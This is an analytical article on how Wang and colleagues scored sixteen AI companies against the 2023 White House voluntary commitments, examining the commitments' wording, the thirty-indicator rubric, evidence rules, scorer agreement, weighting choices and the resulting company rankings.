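# Scoring AI companies on their 2023 White House commitments

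## The eight commitments and the sixteen companies that signed them

The White House voluntary AI commitments are eight undertakings on the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence. Sixteen technology companies accepted them between July 2023 and July 2024. The Biden administration brokered the commitments and regarded them as a stopgap until binding rules arrived. The White House set up no body to check whether the companies kept them, so researchers and watchdog groups have since tried to do so, mostly by scoring what the companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt. It uses the same thirty yes-or-no questions to score every signatory's public record. What the scores mean depends on what each company signed, because some of the promises are much firmer than others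 and the White House changed the wording between the first round and the second.

### What the companies promised

The original text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), from July of that year. It sorts the commitments under three headings. Two of them come under safety:

1. Companies will red-team their models. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose, to learn how it fails or what harm it can do before release. The companies promised a detailed testing regime for every major public release within scope, using independent experts as well as their own staff. They also promised to give significant attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; what a model can do once it has access to tools or physical machinery; whether it can copy itself; and societal harms such as discrimination.
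2. Companies will work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Each company must set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards. The wording gets softer after that. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about threats, so joining one is a clear duty and telling the other members anything is less clearly so.

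Two more come under security:

3. Companies will protect the weights of models they have not released. Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. The companies agreed to treat them as core intellectual property. That means giving access only to staff whose jobs require it, storing the weights in a secure environment, and running a programme to detect insiders who might steal or leak them. A company that publishes its weights for anyone to download, as Stability AI does, has this duty only until the day of release.
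4. Companies will reward outsiders who find flaws. A bug bounty is a programme that pays people for reporting vulnerabilities, and many technology firms already ran one for ordinary software. Here they could either create bounties, contests or prizes for reports of unsafe AI behaviour or add their AI systems to an existing programme.

The remaining four come under trust:

5. Companies will help people recognise AI-generated images, video and sound. The method is content provenance, meaning records or hidden marks that show where a piece of media came from; a watermark is one such mark. The companies also promised tools for checking whether their own system produced a given item. Generated text falls outside this commitment, and so does anything a listener or viewer would easily recognise as artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.
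6. Companies will publish a report on each significant new model within scope. The report should cover what the model can do, where it falls short, which uses suit it and which do not, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of safety tests.
7. Companies will prioritise research on the risks AI poses to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. The explanatory text adds general promises to advance safety research, to protect children and to "empower" trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products.
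8. Companies will develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, among them climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. They will also support training for students and workers, and help citizens understand the technology.

As Wang and colleagues point out, the White House did not define satisfactory conduct for any of the eight commitments, so anyone who wants to score the companies has to set a standard first. An outsider can check fairly quickly whether a company's bug bounty covers its chatbot, but there is no test for when a company has done enough to "advance privacy".

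### Three rounds of signing

President Biden announced the first round of commitments on 21 July 2023, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes him as saying that the companies had a "fundamental obligation" to make sure their products were safe. Commentary from the think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the seven included most of the actors with the expertise and supercomputers to build frontier systems at the time.

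Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple was the last to sign, on 26 July 2024, while it was preparing to release its set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, according to Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024). Wang and colleagues say Apple signed after the product's launch, probably because they count the public announcement, rather than the release to users, as the launch.

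The sixteen companies are of different kinds. The table lists each company's flagship model or system at the end of 2024, meaning the one Wang and colleagues judged most prominent or most capable.

| Company | Signed | Flagship model or system |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | July 2023 | Nova |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) |
| Google | July 2023 | Gemini 1.0 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | Inflection 3.0 / Pi 3.0 |
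| Meta | July 2023 | Llama 3.3 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Phi-4 |
| OpenAI | July 2023 | o1 |
| Adobe | September 2023 | Firefly Image 3 |
| Cohere | September 2023 | Command R+ |
| IBM | September 2023 | Granite 3.0 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | Nemotron-4 340B |
| Palantir | September 2023 | AIP |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | xGen |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | Donovan |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
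| Apple | July 2024 | Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models |

OpenAI and Anthropic build large general-purpose models and sell access to them, which is roughly the business the commitments seem to be written for. The table includes Adobe and Stability AI for their image generators. Nvidia earns its money from chips and also develops models.

The commitments fit Palantir and Scale AI worst. Palantir's entry is AIP, a software platform. As far as Wang and colleagues could tell, the company does not develop frontier models, so a promise to guard unreleased weights hardly applies to it. Scale AI's entry is Donovan, a tool for military and intelligence planning. Much of Scale AI's safety work is red-teaming other developers' models for them before release, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-4. But the first commitment is about red-teaming a company's own models, and Scale AI can be experienced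 at red-teaming other companies' models without having done that. Wang and colleagues thought some of the commitments made little sense for some of the companies that signed them.

The White House seems to have noticed part of the problem by September. Its second-round text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), adds a sentence recognising that AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles, but does not specify which responsibilities go with which role.

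### Which models the promises cover

The commitments in the July text that mention particular models apply only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so those commitments exempt every model already on the market in July 2023. The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier.

The text supports two readings of "current", and the number of later models that were exempt depends on which one is used. If "current" means July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and more new models exceed it as the technology improves. If the threshold moves with the industry, only a model that outperforms every rival's is in scope, and a company that stayed in second place could release models for years without having to red-team them or provide a report.

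In September the White House changed the threshold from the industry's frontier to each company's own, so the commitments now applied to models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company had produced. Suppose a firm whose best model is well behind GPT-4 releases a better one that is still behind GPT-4. All the model-specific duties would apply to that release under the September wording, but none would under the July wording. The White House gave no reason for the change in the document, but it may have been that several of the new signatories could have signed the old wording and never had a model in scope.

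The new wording also has gaps. It exempts a smaller or cheaper model that does not surpass the company's best, however many people use it. A company that builds no models has no "most advanced model" to measure against. Neither document has a clause on whether the September scope replaced the July one for the first seven companies. These gaps matter less for the promises on privacy, child protection and public education, which do not depend on any particular model.

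The September text is also looser in other places. Red-teaming must still cover weapons, hacking and other risks, but now only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That is sensible for an image generator, but it lets the company decide what is relevant. Red-teaming and information sharing must also be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. A company with confidential government or corporate clients could presumably cite its contracts as a reason to withhold information.

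### Who was to check

Only the sixth commitment requires companies to report in public. Under the first, companies also agree to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures, but in the same reports. Those reports describe models, not how a company has kept its commitments. A company could publish a full report on a new model without mentioning who inside the firm can access the weights, and it would not breach any commitment. The sixth commitment also requires companies to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that doing so is responsible.

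A company may be doing what it promised without having published anything about it. This is the main difficulty in scoring the companies from public evidence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge it. They scored the companies anyway because the pledges were public and high-profile, and the companies had themselves spoken up for transparency. That is a fair reason to expect disclosure, but a lack of published evidence does not show that a company broke its promise.

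The White House also set no deadlines. It described the companies as making the commitments "immediately" but gave no date by which a company had to join a forum or open a bounty. There was no penalty for failing to do so and no procedure for checking. On the day of the announcement, Fortune (2023) carried a report that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. When Apple signed a year later, Tech Brew still described experts as sceptical about pledges that had no means of enforcement.

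Lawyers at the firm DWT took a kinder view in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). They argued that binding rules would take time, and that the commitments meanwhile offered "some measure of accountability" and a possible framework for later government action. The administration claimed little more. Its July document described the commitments as only a first step and stated that managing the risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. The fact sheet from the first announcement, preserved in full in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), promised that the administration would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities".

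### After the executive order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave federal agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which announced Apple's signature, says the order "built on" the commitments. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

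Rescinding the order did not end the commitments, which were promises by companies and had never been part of it. Wang and colleagues record that nobody undid them. In both versions of the text, the companies intend the commitments to stay in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. Neither version gives an expiry date or mentions a change of president. If anything, rescinding the order delayed the end of the commitments, because the order was one of the things that might have developed into such regulations. The text doesn't specify whose regulations would count or who would decide that they cover the same issues.

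Only one well-documented episode bears on whether companies still felt bound by the commitments, and it is ambiguous. In November 2024, after the election, several AI companies affirmed that their commitments had not changed. Then in early 2025 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its transparency site without announcing it. TechCrunch reported the removal, and All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments* rewords the story. Within hours of TechCrunch's report, Anthropic told the publication that it remained committed to them, that the site still reflected its progress, and that it would add a section citing them directly. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, groups the company's practices by theme and lists related pledges under each, including the G7's code of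 conduct for AI developers and the safety commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul.

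## How the commitments became thirty yes-or-no indicators

The White House had not set a standard for judging whether companies met the eight commitments, so Wang and colleagues split them into thirty yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and defined what would count as a yes to each. A yes earns one point and a no earns none, and a company's score is the percentage of the thirty points it earns. They modelled the method on the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rated AI developers on how much they disclosed. Two of the paper's four authors, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, had helped write that index.

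The indicators follow the White House's wording. When a commitment lists several duties, each duty usually became its own indicator. In the seventh commitment, for instance, the promises on trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and child protection are worth one point each, but the promise to manage the risks of AI proactively has no indicator of its own. Each commitment has between two and seven indicators.

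| Commitment | Indicators | Share of total score | What the indicators cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 10.0% | Internal testing; external testing; coverage of the listed risks |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 13.3% | Sharing with companies; sharing with government; membership of a forum; whether the forum shares information on risks |
| 3. Model weight security | 3 | 10.0% | Security of the weights; insider threat detection; limits on staff access |
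| 4. Bug bounties | 2 | 6.7% | A new bounty, contest or prize; AI systems in an existing bounty |
| 5. Content provenance | 4 | 13.3% | Marking of audio; marking of images and video; a detection tool; work on common standards |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 23.3% | Capabilities; limitations; appropriate uses; inappropriate uses; safety evaluations; societal risks; results of adversarial testing |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 13.3% | Trust and safety teams; safety research; privacy; child protection |
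| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 10.0% | Research and development; training for students and workers; public understanding |

Wang and colleagues describe every indicator as a verbatim excerpt from the commitments. That is mostly true, but taking a phrase out of its sentence can change how much it requires. For example, the White House's remark that a forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about threats became a point that a company either earns or doesn't.

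### From a promise to a score

Under the commitment on bug bounties, for example, companies can either create new bounties, contests or prizes, or add their AI systems to an existing programme. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator.

Each indicator has its own criteria. To earn the point for a new bounty, a company must reward outsiders for reporting safety problems or vulnerabilities in its models. The programme must cover the flagship model or system, and the company must publicly explain what the programme does and how to take part. A general company-wide bounty does not count. To earn the point for an existing bounty, the company must have expanded it to cover AI systems.

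Google already had a bounty programme and extended it in 2023 to attacks specific to generative AI. The scorers gave it the point for an existing bounty but not the point for a new one, because it had not created one. They gave Inflection only the point for a new bounty, because it ran a closed pilot bounty and had no existing programme to extend.

On an ordinary reading of "or", both companies had done everything the commitment asked, but each got only one point out of two. Adobe, Amazon and Meta lost a point in the same way. If either route had earned both points, the average score for this commitment would have risen from 34% to 50%, and Google would have tied with Anthropic overall. OpenAI got both points for a single announcement. This is a small flaw in a rubric of thirty questions, but it means that full marks for this commitment require more than the White House asked for.

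The scorers kept refining the criteria as they scored and found out where they disagreed. Some of the criteria seem to reflect the cases that caused disagreement. For example, the criterion for sharing information with government excludes Senate testimony, because the company does not initiate it and it is not ongoing. Cohere and Stability AI had both taken part in a Senate forum on AI, and both scored zero because of this exclusion. Refining the criteria during scoring helps the scorers treat similar companies alike, but it also fits the criteria to these sixteen companies, and nobody knows yet how well they would work on others.

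The authors chose yes-or-no answers partly because they are easier to give consistently than marks out of ten. They also wanted each question to be narrow enough to decide. They concede that the format may be "potentially reductive". For example, Google and Palantir both got zero for covering the listed risks in red-teaming. Google reported testing its Gemini models for a broad range of dangers, including weapons and societal harms, but not for what happens when a model uses tools. The scorers found no report of red-teaming by Palantir.

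### What counts as evidence

A company gets a point only if the search found public documents from the company that showed it had done what the indicator describes, except that scorers gave a default point when an indicator did not apply to the company. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer for companies to control their own scores through what they decide to publish.

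The scorers gave no points for plans. For example, Apple had announced that it would label AI-generated images in their metadata, the descriptive information stored with a file, but it got no points for this because the scorers found no evidence that it had started.

In practice, the paper was a little less strict about whose documents it used. All sixteen companies got a point for belonging to a forum on safety standards, and for fifteen of them the cited evidence includes a membership list from NIST, the US standards agency. For Salesforce's work on child protection, the paper cites a 2019 page from Thorn, a charity that fights child sexual abuse. This probably does little harm, since NIST's list of its own members is, if anything, better evidence than a company's own claim of membership.

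The authors gathered the documents in three stages:

1. They went through each company's public material by hand and picked out the relevant blog posts, technical reports, model cards, usage policies and safety frameworks. A model card is a short document that describes a model's abilities, limits and intended uses.
2. They ran a script that put a question to Perplexity, an AI search engine, for every pairing of a company with an indicator. The question was what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator's text, and it asked for links. The authors then read the linked documents themselves.
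3. They pooled the results of both searches and scored from the pool.

Sixteen companies and thirty indicators make 480 pairs, so the script did much of the searching, but it did not assign scores. Wang and colleagues also tried search tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and they report in the conference version that Perplexity was the best at finding relevant documents they did not already have. The query covers only things a company has done that might fit a promise, not things that might break one. This matches the scoring, which does not deduct points for contrary conduct.

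The scores use evidence up to 31 December 2024, so they don't cover anything the companies have done since. By that date, the first seven signatories had had about seventeen months to act and publish, the next eight more than fifteen, and Apple only five. Wang and colleagues posted the paper in August 2025, more than seven months after the cut-off.

A smaller problem is that several entries in the reference list, including Amazon's bug bounty page and Microsoft's page on its Copilot bounty, have an access date of 24 May 2025, after the December cut-off. This may be the date of a repeat visit to pages first read before the cut-off. But companies edit web pages, so a page's content in May doesn't prove what was on it in December.

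The evidence also has no firm starting date. The Perplexity query went back to the beginning of 2023, before the commitments existed, and the manual search went back further. Meta earned its points for climate research and AI education with pages from 2022. This is defensible, because a company that was already doing what it later promised is still keeping the promise, but it means that a high score is not evidence that signing changed the company's behavior.

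### When a company has published nothing

The main objection to this evidence rule is that a company that guards its model weights carefully but never discusses the subject gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected.

A company can also score zero on an indicator because it published something too vague to meet the criteria, or because the searchers missed a document. Wang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of documents but do not claim to have found everything, because companies take pages down or bury them several layers deep in their websites.

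The authors accept that a company may keep quiet about its defences for security reasons, and that it may have no right to disclose what it has shared with a government or a competitor. They reply that the pledges were public and that most companies could say more without real harm to their finances, reputation or security. As evidence, they note that at least one company had met each of the indicators on weight security. If one company can say it has a programme for detecting insider threats, presumably others can too.

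These are good arguments for publishing more, but they don't show whether a silent company is keeping its promise. How strongly silence counts as evidence against a company depends on how likely the company would be to publish if it were keeping the promise. To use invented numbers, suppose that half the companies have an insider threat programme and only one in ten of those mentions it in public. A company with no public evidence still has a 47% chance of having a programme, barely below the 50% you would have guessed before looking. Now suppose that half the companies run a bug bounty and nine in ten of those advertise it, since a bounty that nobody has heard of attracts few reports. A company with no public evidence then has only a 9% chance of running one.

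A zero is stronger evidence of a broken commitment for some indicators than for others. Companies committed to publishing reports, so a missing report on a model within scope comes close to a broken commitment. A zero is fairly strong evidence for bug bounties, although some programmes are by invitation only, and weak evidence for weight security. Private information sharing is the oddest case, because the criteria require the shared information to be non-public, but the scorers need public proof that companies share it.

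Researchers can also ask companies for information instead of searching for documents. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, published correspondence with technology companies, including a request dated 18 December 2024 that asked Amazon for a statement on its voluntary AI commitments. Amazon's communications staff replied that they were still waiting for information from within the company. A company's reply may be no easier to verify than its blog posts, but asking lets the company point to something the searchers missed. Wang and colleagues do not describe any step at which the companies could see or dispute their scores.

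### One model per company

Some indicators, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations, can only be scored for a particular model. For these, Wang and colleagues scored only each company's flagship, the model or system they judged most "salient and/or capable" at the end of 2024, based partly on the company's own description of it. They argue that this choice suits the commitments because both versions of the text refer to companies' leading models, but they acknowledge that other models may also fall within scope.

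"Salient" and "capable" can describe different models, and for Google neither seems to describe Gemini 1.0. Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, followed with Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, and released a first version of Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, so Gemini 1.0 was two generations old by the cut-off. Google's points for reporting appropriate and inappropriate uses are based on the model card and prohibited-use policy for Gemma, a separate family of models from Gemini that Google lets anyone download.

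The choice of Phi-4 as Microsoft's flagship is stranger. Phi-4 is small by design, with 14 billion parameters, and most people who used Microsoft's AI in 2024 used the Copilot assistant, which ran largely on OpenAI's models. The choice is defensible because Phi-4 may well have been the most capable general-purpose language model that Microsoft built and released itself. However, it seems to have lowered the company's score. The scorers gave Microsoft no point for safety evaluations because the Phi-4 report had no results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and they found nothing on societal risks. Developers have less reason to run weapons tests on a small model than on a very large one.

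On some indicators, Microsoft got credit for products unrelated to Phi-4. One of its bug bounty points comes from Copilot. Its point for a tool that identifies AI-generated content comes from a service that checks images made with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which Microsoft sells through its cloud. But for the indicator on sharing information with government, the scorers looked for information about Microsoft's own models and excluded the OpenAI models it resells.

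Amazon's scores show the same unevenness. The scorers denied it the point for insider threat detection because they found no evidence specific to Nova, its flagship model. But they gave it the point for internal red-teaming based on a post about its AI systems in general, which used an older model, Titan, as its example.

These examples suggest that the flagship rule was applied more loosely than it was written, and that comparisons between companies a point or two apart depend on how it was applied. They don't show that the scores are too high or too low overall. Using a newer Gemini report, for example, might have raised or lowered Google's score by a point.

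### How often the two scorers agreed

Two of the four authors scored all 480 pairs independently, and each had to supply a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 and settled on a final score for each. Wang and colleagues describe the agreement rate as "substantial" and attribute the disagreements mainly to ambiguous wording in the commitments, uncertainty about how a commitment applied to a given company, and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

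Some of the 75.6% agreement would be expected by chance, because two people who answered every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

To work it out you need to know how often each scorer said yes, which the authors do not report. The final scores give a rough idea. In the full paper's company tables they come to 255 points out of 480, or 53%. (The stated average varies between 52% and 54% across the versions of the paper.) If both scorers said yes 53% of the time, they would both say yes by chance on 0.53 × 0.53 of the pairs and both say no on 0.47 × 0.47. Together that is about 50%. Then:

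kappa ≈ (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

A kappa of 0.51 means the scorers achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Researchers commonly class this as "moderate" agreement, and "substantial" starts at 0.61.

This estimate changes little with the assumed share of yes scores. If both scorers had said yes 40% of the time, or 60%, kappa would be 0.49. Calculating the exact figure would require both scorers' initial scores. Wang and colleagues link to a public repository for their search scripts and compiled sources, but they describe releasing only the final scores.

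The 117 disputed pairs average about seven per company, out of thirty indicators. Bug bounties again show how close the judgments could be. Anthropic's invitation-only bounty and Inflection's closed pilot each earned a point for a new programme, but Cohere's invitation-only bounty did not, because the scorers thought the company had published too little about it. That may be right, but another pair of scorers could easily have decided otherwise.

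If a second panel settled a company's seven disputed points by tossing coins, the company's total would typically vary by one or two points, or roughly four or five percentage points. This is only a rough guide, because a real panel would do better than coins and the disputes were probably not spread evenly across companies. Variation of this size is much too small to matter between OpenAI's 25 points and Apple's 4, but it could matter a good deal between first and fourth place, where the companies are one point apart.

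The two scorers also worked from the same documents and developed the criteria with their co-authors. Their agreement therefore measures how consistently they applied a shared standard, not whether that standard was a good reading of the commitments. On the bug bounty "or", for example, they could agree perfectly and still be stricter than the White House.

### How the points add up

Every indicator has equal weight, so commitments with more indicators have more influence on the total score. Public reporting has seven indicators and bug bounties have two, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much.

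Reporting has seven indicators because the White House listed seven things that a report should cover, and each became a yes-or-no question. Nobody decided that reporting was that much more important. As a result, describing what a model can do, which every company does anyway because it helps to sell the product, adds as much to a company's score as running a programme to catch insiders who might steal the model's weights.

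Wang and colleagues base the overall ranking on the thirty indicators, but they also publish a separate percentage score for each of the eight commitments. Averaging those eight scores instead would make each commitment 12.5% of the total. Recalculated this way from their company tables, the average across all sixteen companies falls from 53% to 49%, because the companies did fairly well on public reporting, which would count for less, and badly on bug bounties and weight security, which would count for more.

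Counting each commitment equally also puts Microsoft ahead of Google, by 73.5% to 72.2%. On total points, Google leads by 23 to 22, or 77% to 73%.

This happens because a point is worth more in some commitments than in others. Google has one more point than Microsoft in each of three commitments: red-teaming, public reporting and research on societal risks. These are worth a third, a seventh and a quarter of a commitment, or about 0.73 in total. Microsoft has one more point than Google in weight security and one more in bug bounties, worth a third and a half of a commitment, or about 0.83 in total.

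Weighting each commitment equally is no more neutral than weighting each indicator equally. It makes a single bug bounty question worth three and a half times as much as a question about public reports, with no obvious justification. Weighting each promise by how much harm it might prevent would be more meaningful, but it would require judgments about risk that the White House did not make and the paper does not include. OpenAI ranks first and Apple last under either equal weighting.

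## Company scores, from 83% to 13%

OpenAI scored highest among the signatories, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13%). The average was 16 points (53.3%), and the median was 50%. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the average, was 19.5 percentage points.

The table uses the percentages in the September 2025 version of the paper by Wang and colleagues. The points are those percentages converted back to whole numbers of indicators. The Frontier Model Forum, in the third column, is an industry body for AI safety that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined it in May 2024.

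| Company | Signed | Forum member | Points out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 24 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50% |
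| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 15 | 50% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 14 | 47% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 13 | 43% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 12 | 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 11 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 11 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 4 | 13% |

Wang and colleagues sort the companies into three groups. Four companies score at least one standard deviation above the average, Apple scores more than one below it, and the other eleven are in between. These cutoffs are a bit arbitrary. Microsoft clears the upper one by about half a percentage point and would drop into the middle group if it lost a single indicator. The middle group includes both Meta and Amazon, with 20 points each, and Inflection, with 11. The widest gaps between consecutive scores are the four points between Meta and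 IBM and the seven between the three companies on 11 points and Apple.

Nine companies sit between 16 points and 11, close enough together that the scorers' disagreements could have changed their order.

Companies with the same total can have quite different records. Amazon and Meta tied, but Amazon earned a point for weight security and six of the seven points for public reporting, while Meta earned none for weight security and five for reporting. Meta made up the difference with one more point than Amazon for red-teaming and one more for work on society's greatest challenges.

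### OpenAI's twenty-five points

OpenAI earned every available point for red-teaming, information sharing, bug bounties and content provenance, which together supply thirteen of its 25. It missed five indicators:

- a programme to detect insider threats;
- reporting the limitations of its flagship model, o1;
- reporting which uses suit the model;
- empowering its trust and safety teams;
- helping citizens understand AI.

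No company got the point for citizens' understanding. Only Google and Inflection got the point for trust and safety teams, which required a company to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Anthropic was the only company with published evidence of an insider threat programme.

Several companies earned both reporting points, and even Inflection, with fewer than half of OpenAI's points, earned the one for limitations. The criteria ask for limitations of the particular model, so a general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't count. Companies also promised to publish these reports, so gaps in them are stronger evidence of a shortfall than silence about insider threats. An argument that OpenAI fell short of a promise would best start with these two points.

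OpenAI leads Anthropic by one point because of the eighth commitment, on society's greatest challenges, where OpenAI earned two of the three points and Anthropic none. Without that commitment, Anthropic would lead by 24 points to 23, out of a possible 27. The two companies tie at eleven on the twelve safety and security indicators, which cover red-teaming, information sharing, weight security and bug bounties. Google has seven of those twelve and Microsoft eight, so the gap between the top two and the next two is much wider on safety and security than in the overall ranking.

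### Apple's four points

Apple earned four points. All sixteen signatories earned two of these, one for belonging to NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium and one for reporting what their models can do. Apple's other two points are for safety research and privacy. The Apple documents that Wang and colleagues cite include a paper on reducing toxic output from language models and a description of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling AI requests on its own servers while protecting users' data.

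In Apple's defence, it signed only five months before the cut-off, which is why Wang and colleagues call it a "notable outlier". That left it little time to set up a bug bounty or arrange outside testing, and before signing it had less reason to document the practices the commitments cover.

Still, Apple's late signature can't fully explain its score. The scorers could count relevant material Apple published in 2023 or early 2024, before it signed. A company can also prepare public reports quickly once it decides to write them. Amazon released its Nova models in December 2024, the last month that counted, and earned six of the seven reporting points. Apple published a technical paper on its models in 2024 and earned one. It was the only signatory without a point for reporting inappropriate uses, a requirement most companies can meet with a list of prohibited uses.

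Apple received none of the four points for content provenance, which it had to earn because its models produce images. If it had offered no image generation, the scorers would have given it all four, doubling its total to eight.

### Points for commitments that don't apply

Those four points would have been default points. The scorers gave all four provenance points by default to eight companies whose flagship models don't generate audio or images: Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. The only justification they gave for Inflection's point on each of the four indicators is that its flagship models produce neither. These four points make up more than a third of Inflection's total.

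Amazon received one default point because Nova did not generate audio. Palantir received three more for the whole commitment on weight security, presumably because it has no weights of its own. So half of Palantir's 14 points are default points. Across all the companies, default points make up at least 36 of the 256 points awarded, or about one in seven.

Giving Inflection the watermarking point by default is defensible, because a company that makes no images can't have broken a promise to mark them, and a zero would suggest that it had. The default point is right if the score is meant to measure how much of the pledge a company has left unfulfilled. But the other points are based on public documents, and Inflection has none on watermarking because it has nothing to watermark.

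One of the four default points, for the fourth provenance indicator, is also hard to defend. The indicator covers work with other companies and standards bodies on a shared technical framework for distinguishing AI-generated media from other media, and a company can help write a standard without selling an image generator. The White House text asks for this work only "as appropriate", which gives a company that builds text models grounds to decline, but that is weaker than the promise not applying to it at all.

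A simple alternative is to remove the inapplicable indicators from both the company's points and the points available. Anthropic then has 20 points out of 26 instead of 24 out of 30. The table shows the results for the nine companies affected. These results are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the paper.

| Company | Published score | Points without inapplicable indicators | Recalculated score |
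|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 20 of 26 | 77% |
| Amazon | 67% | 19 of 29 | 66% |
| IBM | 53% | 12 of 26 | 46% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| Salesforce | 50% | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| Palantir | 47% | 7 of 23 | 30% |
| Cohere | 43% | 9 of 26 | 35% |
| Scale AI | 40% | 8 of 26 | 31% |
| Inflection | 37% | 7 of 26 | 27% |

The average across all sixteen companies falls from 53% to about 49%. The top of the ranking hardly changes, although Anthropic and Google are now nearly tied at 76.9% and 76.7%.

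The ranking changes more lower down. Palantir drops from tenth place to fourteenth. Adobe and Stability AI keep their 37% because they do make image generators and so had to earn their provenance points. They move up from joint thirteenth to joint tenth, while Inflection, which had been tied with them, falls ten percentage points behind.

This method also has a drawback, because it scores companies on different sets of questions. The provenance indicators were easy, with the eight companies that have audio or image models earning 27 of the 32 available points. Removing those indicators for a company that makes only text models leaves it with a harder test than Adobe's. The fairest comparison may be to drop the provenance commitment for everyone, which gives Adobe and Inflection 7 out of 26 points each. Adobe's lead over Inflection in the recalculated table comes entirely from its work on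 provenance. That work was real, but Inflection had no image generator to do it for.

### Forum members and early signatories

Wang and colleagues report that members of the Frontier Model Forum average 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 average 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Apple is in neither signing group.

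The six Forum members hold the top six places, which is very unlikely to be luck. If membership had no connection with scores, the chance of this would be 1 in 8,008, because there are 8,008 ways to choose six companies out of sixteen. The reason for the connection is much less clear.

Part of the gap between forum members and other companies comes from the scoring itself. Two of the thirty indicators cover whether a company shares safety information with other companies and whether it belongs to a forum that shares information about risks. Forum membership was enough to earn both points. Meta, for instance, received both with no evidence cited except its membership. Without those two indicators, members average about 73% and other companies about 42%, which narrows the gap from 34 percentage points to about 31. Most of the gap therefore has another source.

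Default points, however, narrow the gap between Forum members and other companies. Seven of the eight companies that received the four provenance points by default are outside the Forum, as is Palantir, which received three extra points. Without the inapplicable indicators, Forum members average 74% and the others 34%.

The gap between Forum members and the other companies is also much wider for safety and security than for trust. Forum members earned 68% of the available points for safety and security, and the others earned 20%. On the four trust commitments, they earned 79% and 54%. The ten companies outside the Forum earned a combined 24 of a possible 120 points for safety and security. Ten of those points are for membership of the NIST consortium, which every signatory had, and three are Palantir's default points. That leaves eleven points for everything else under safety and security,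 which covers testing models, sharing information, protecting weights and paying outsiders to find flaws.

The second pattern, in which early signatories do better, is nearly the same as the first. The July group consists of the six Forum members and Inflection, and none of the September signatories had joined the Forum by the end of 2024. This leaves no late signatories inside the Forum to compare with the early ones, and outside it, Inflection is the only early signatory to compare with the rest.

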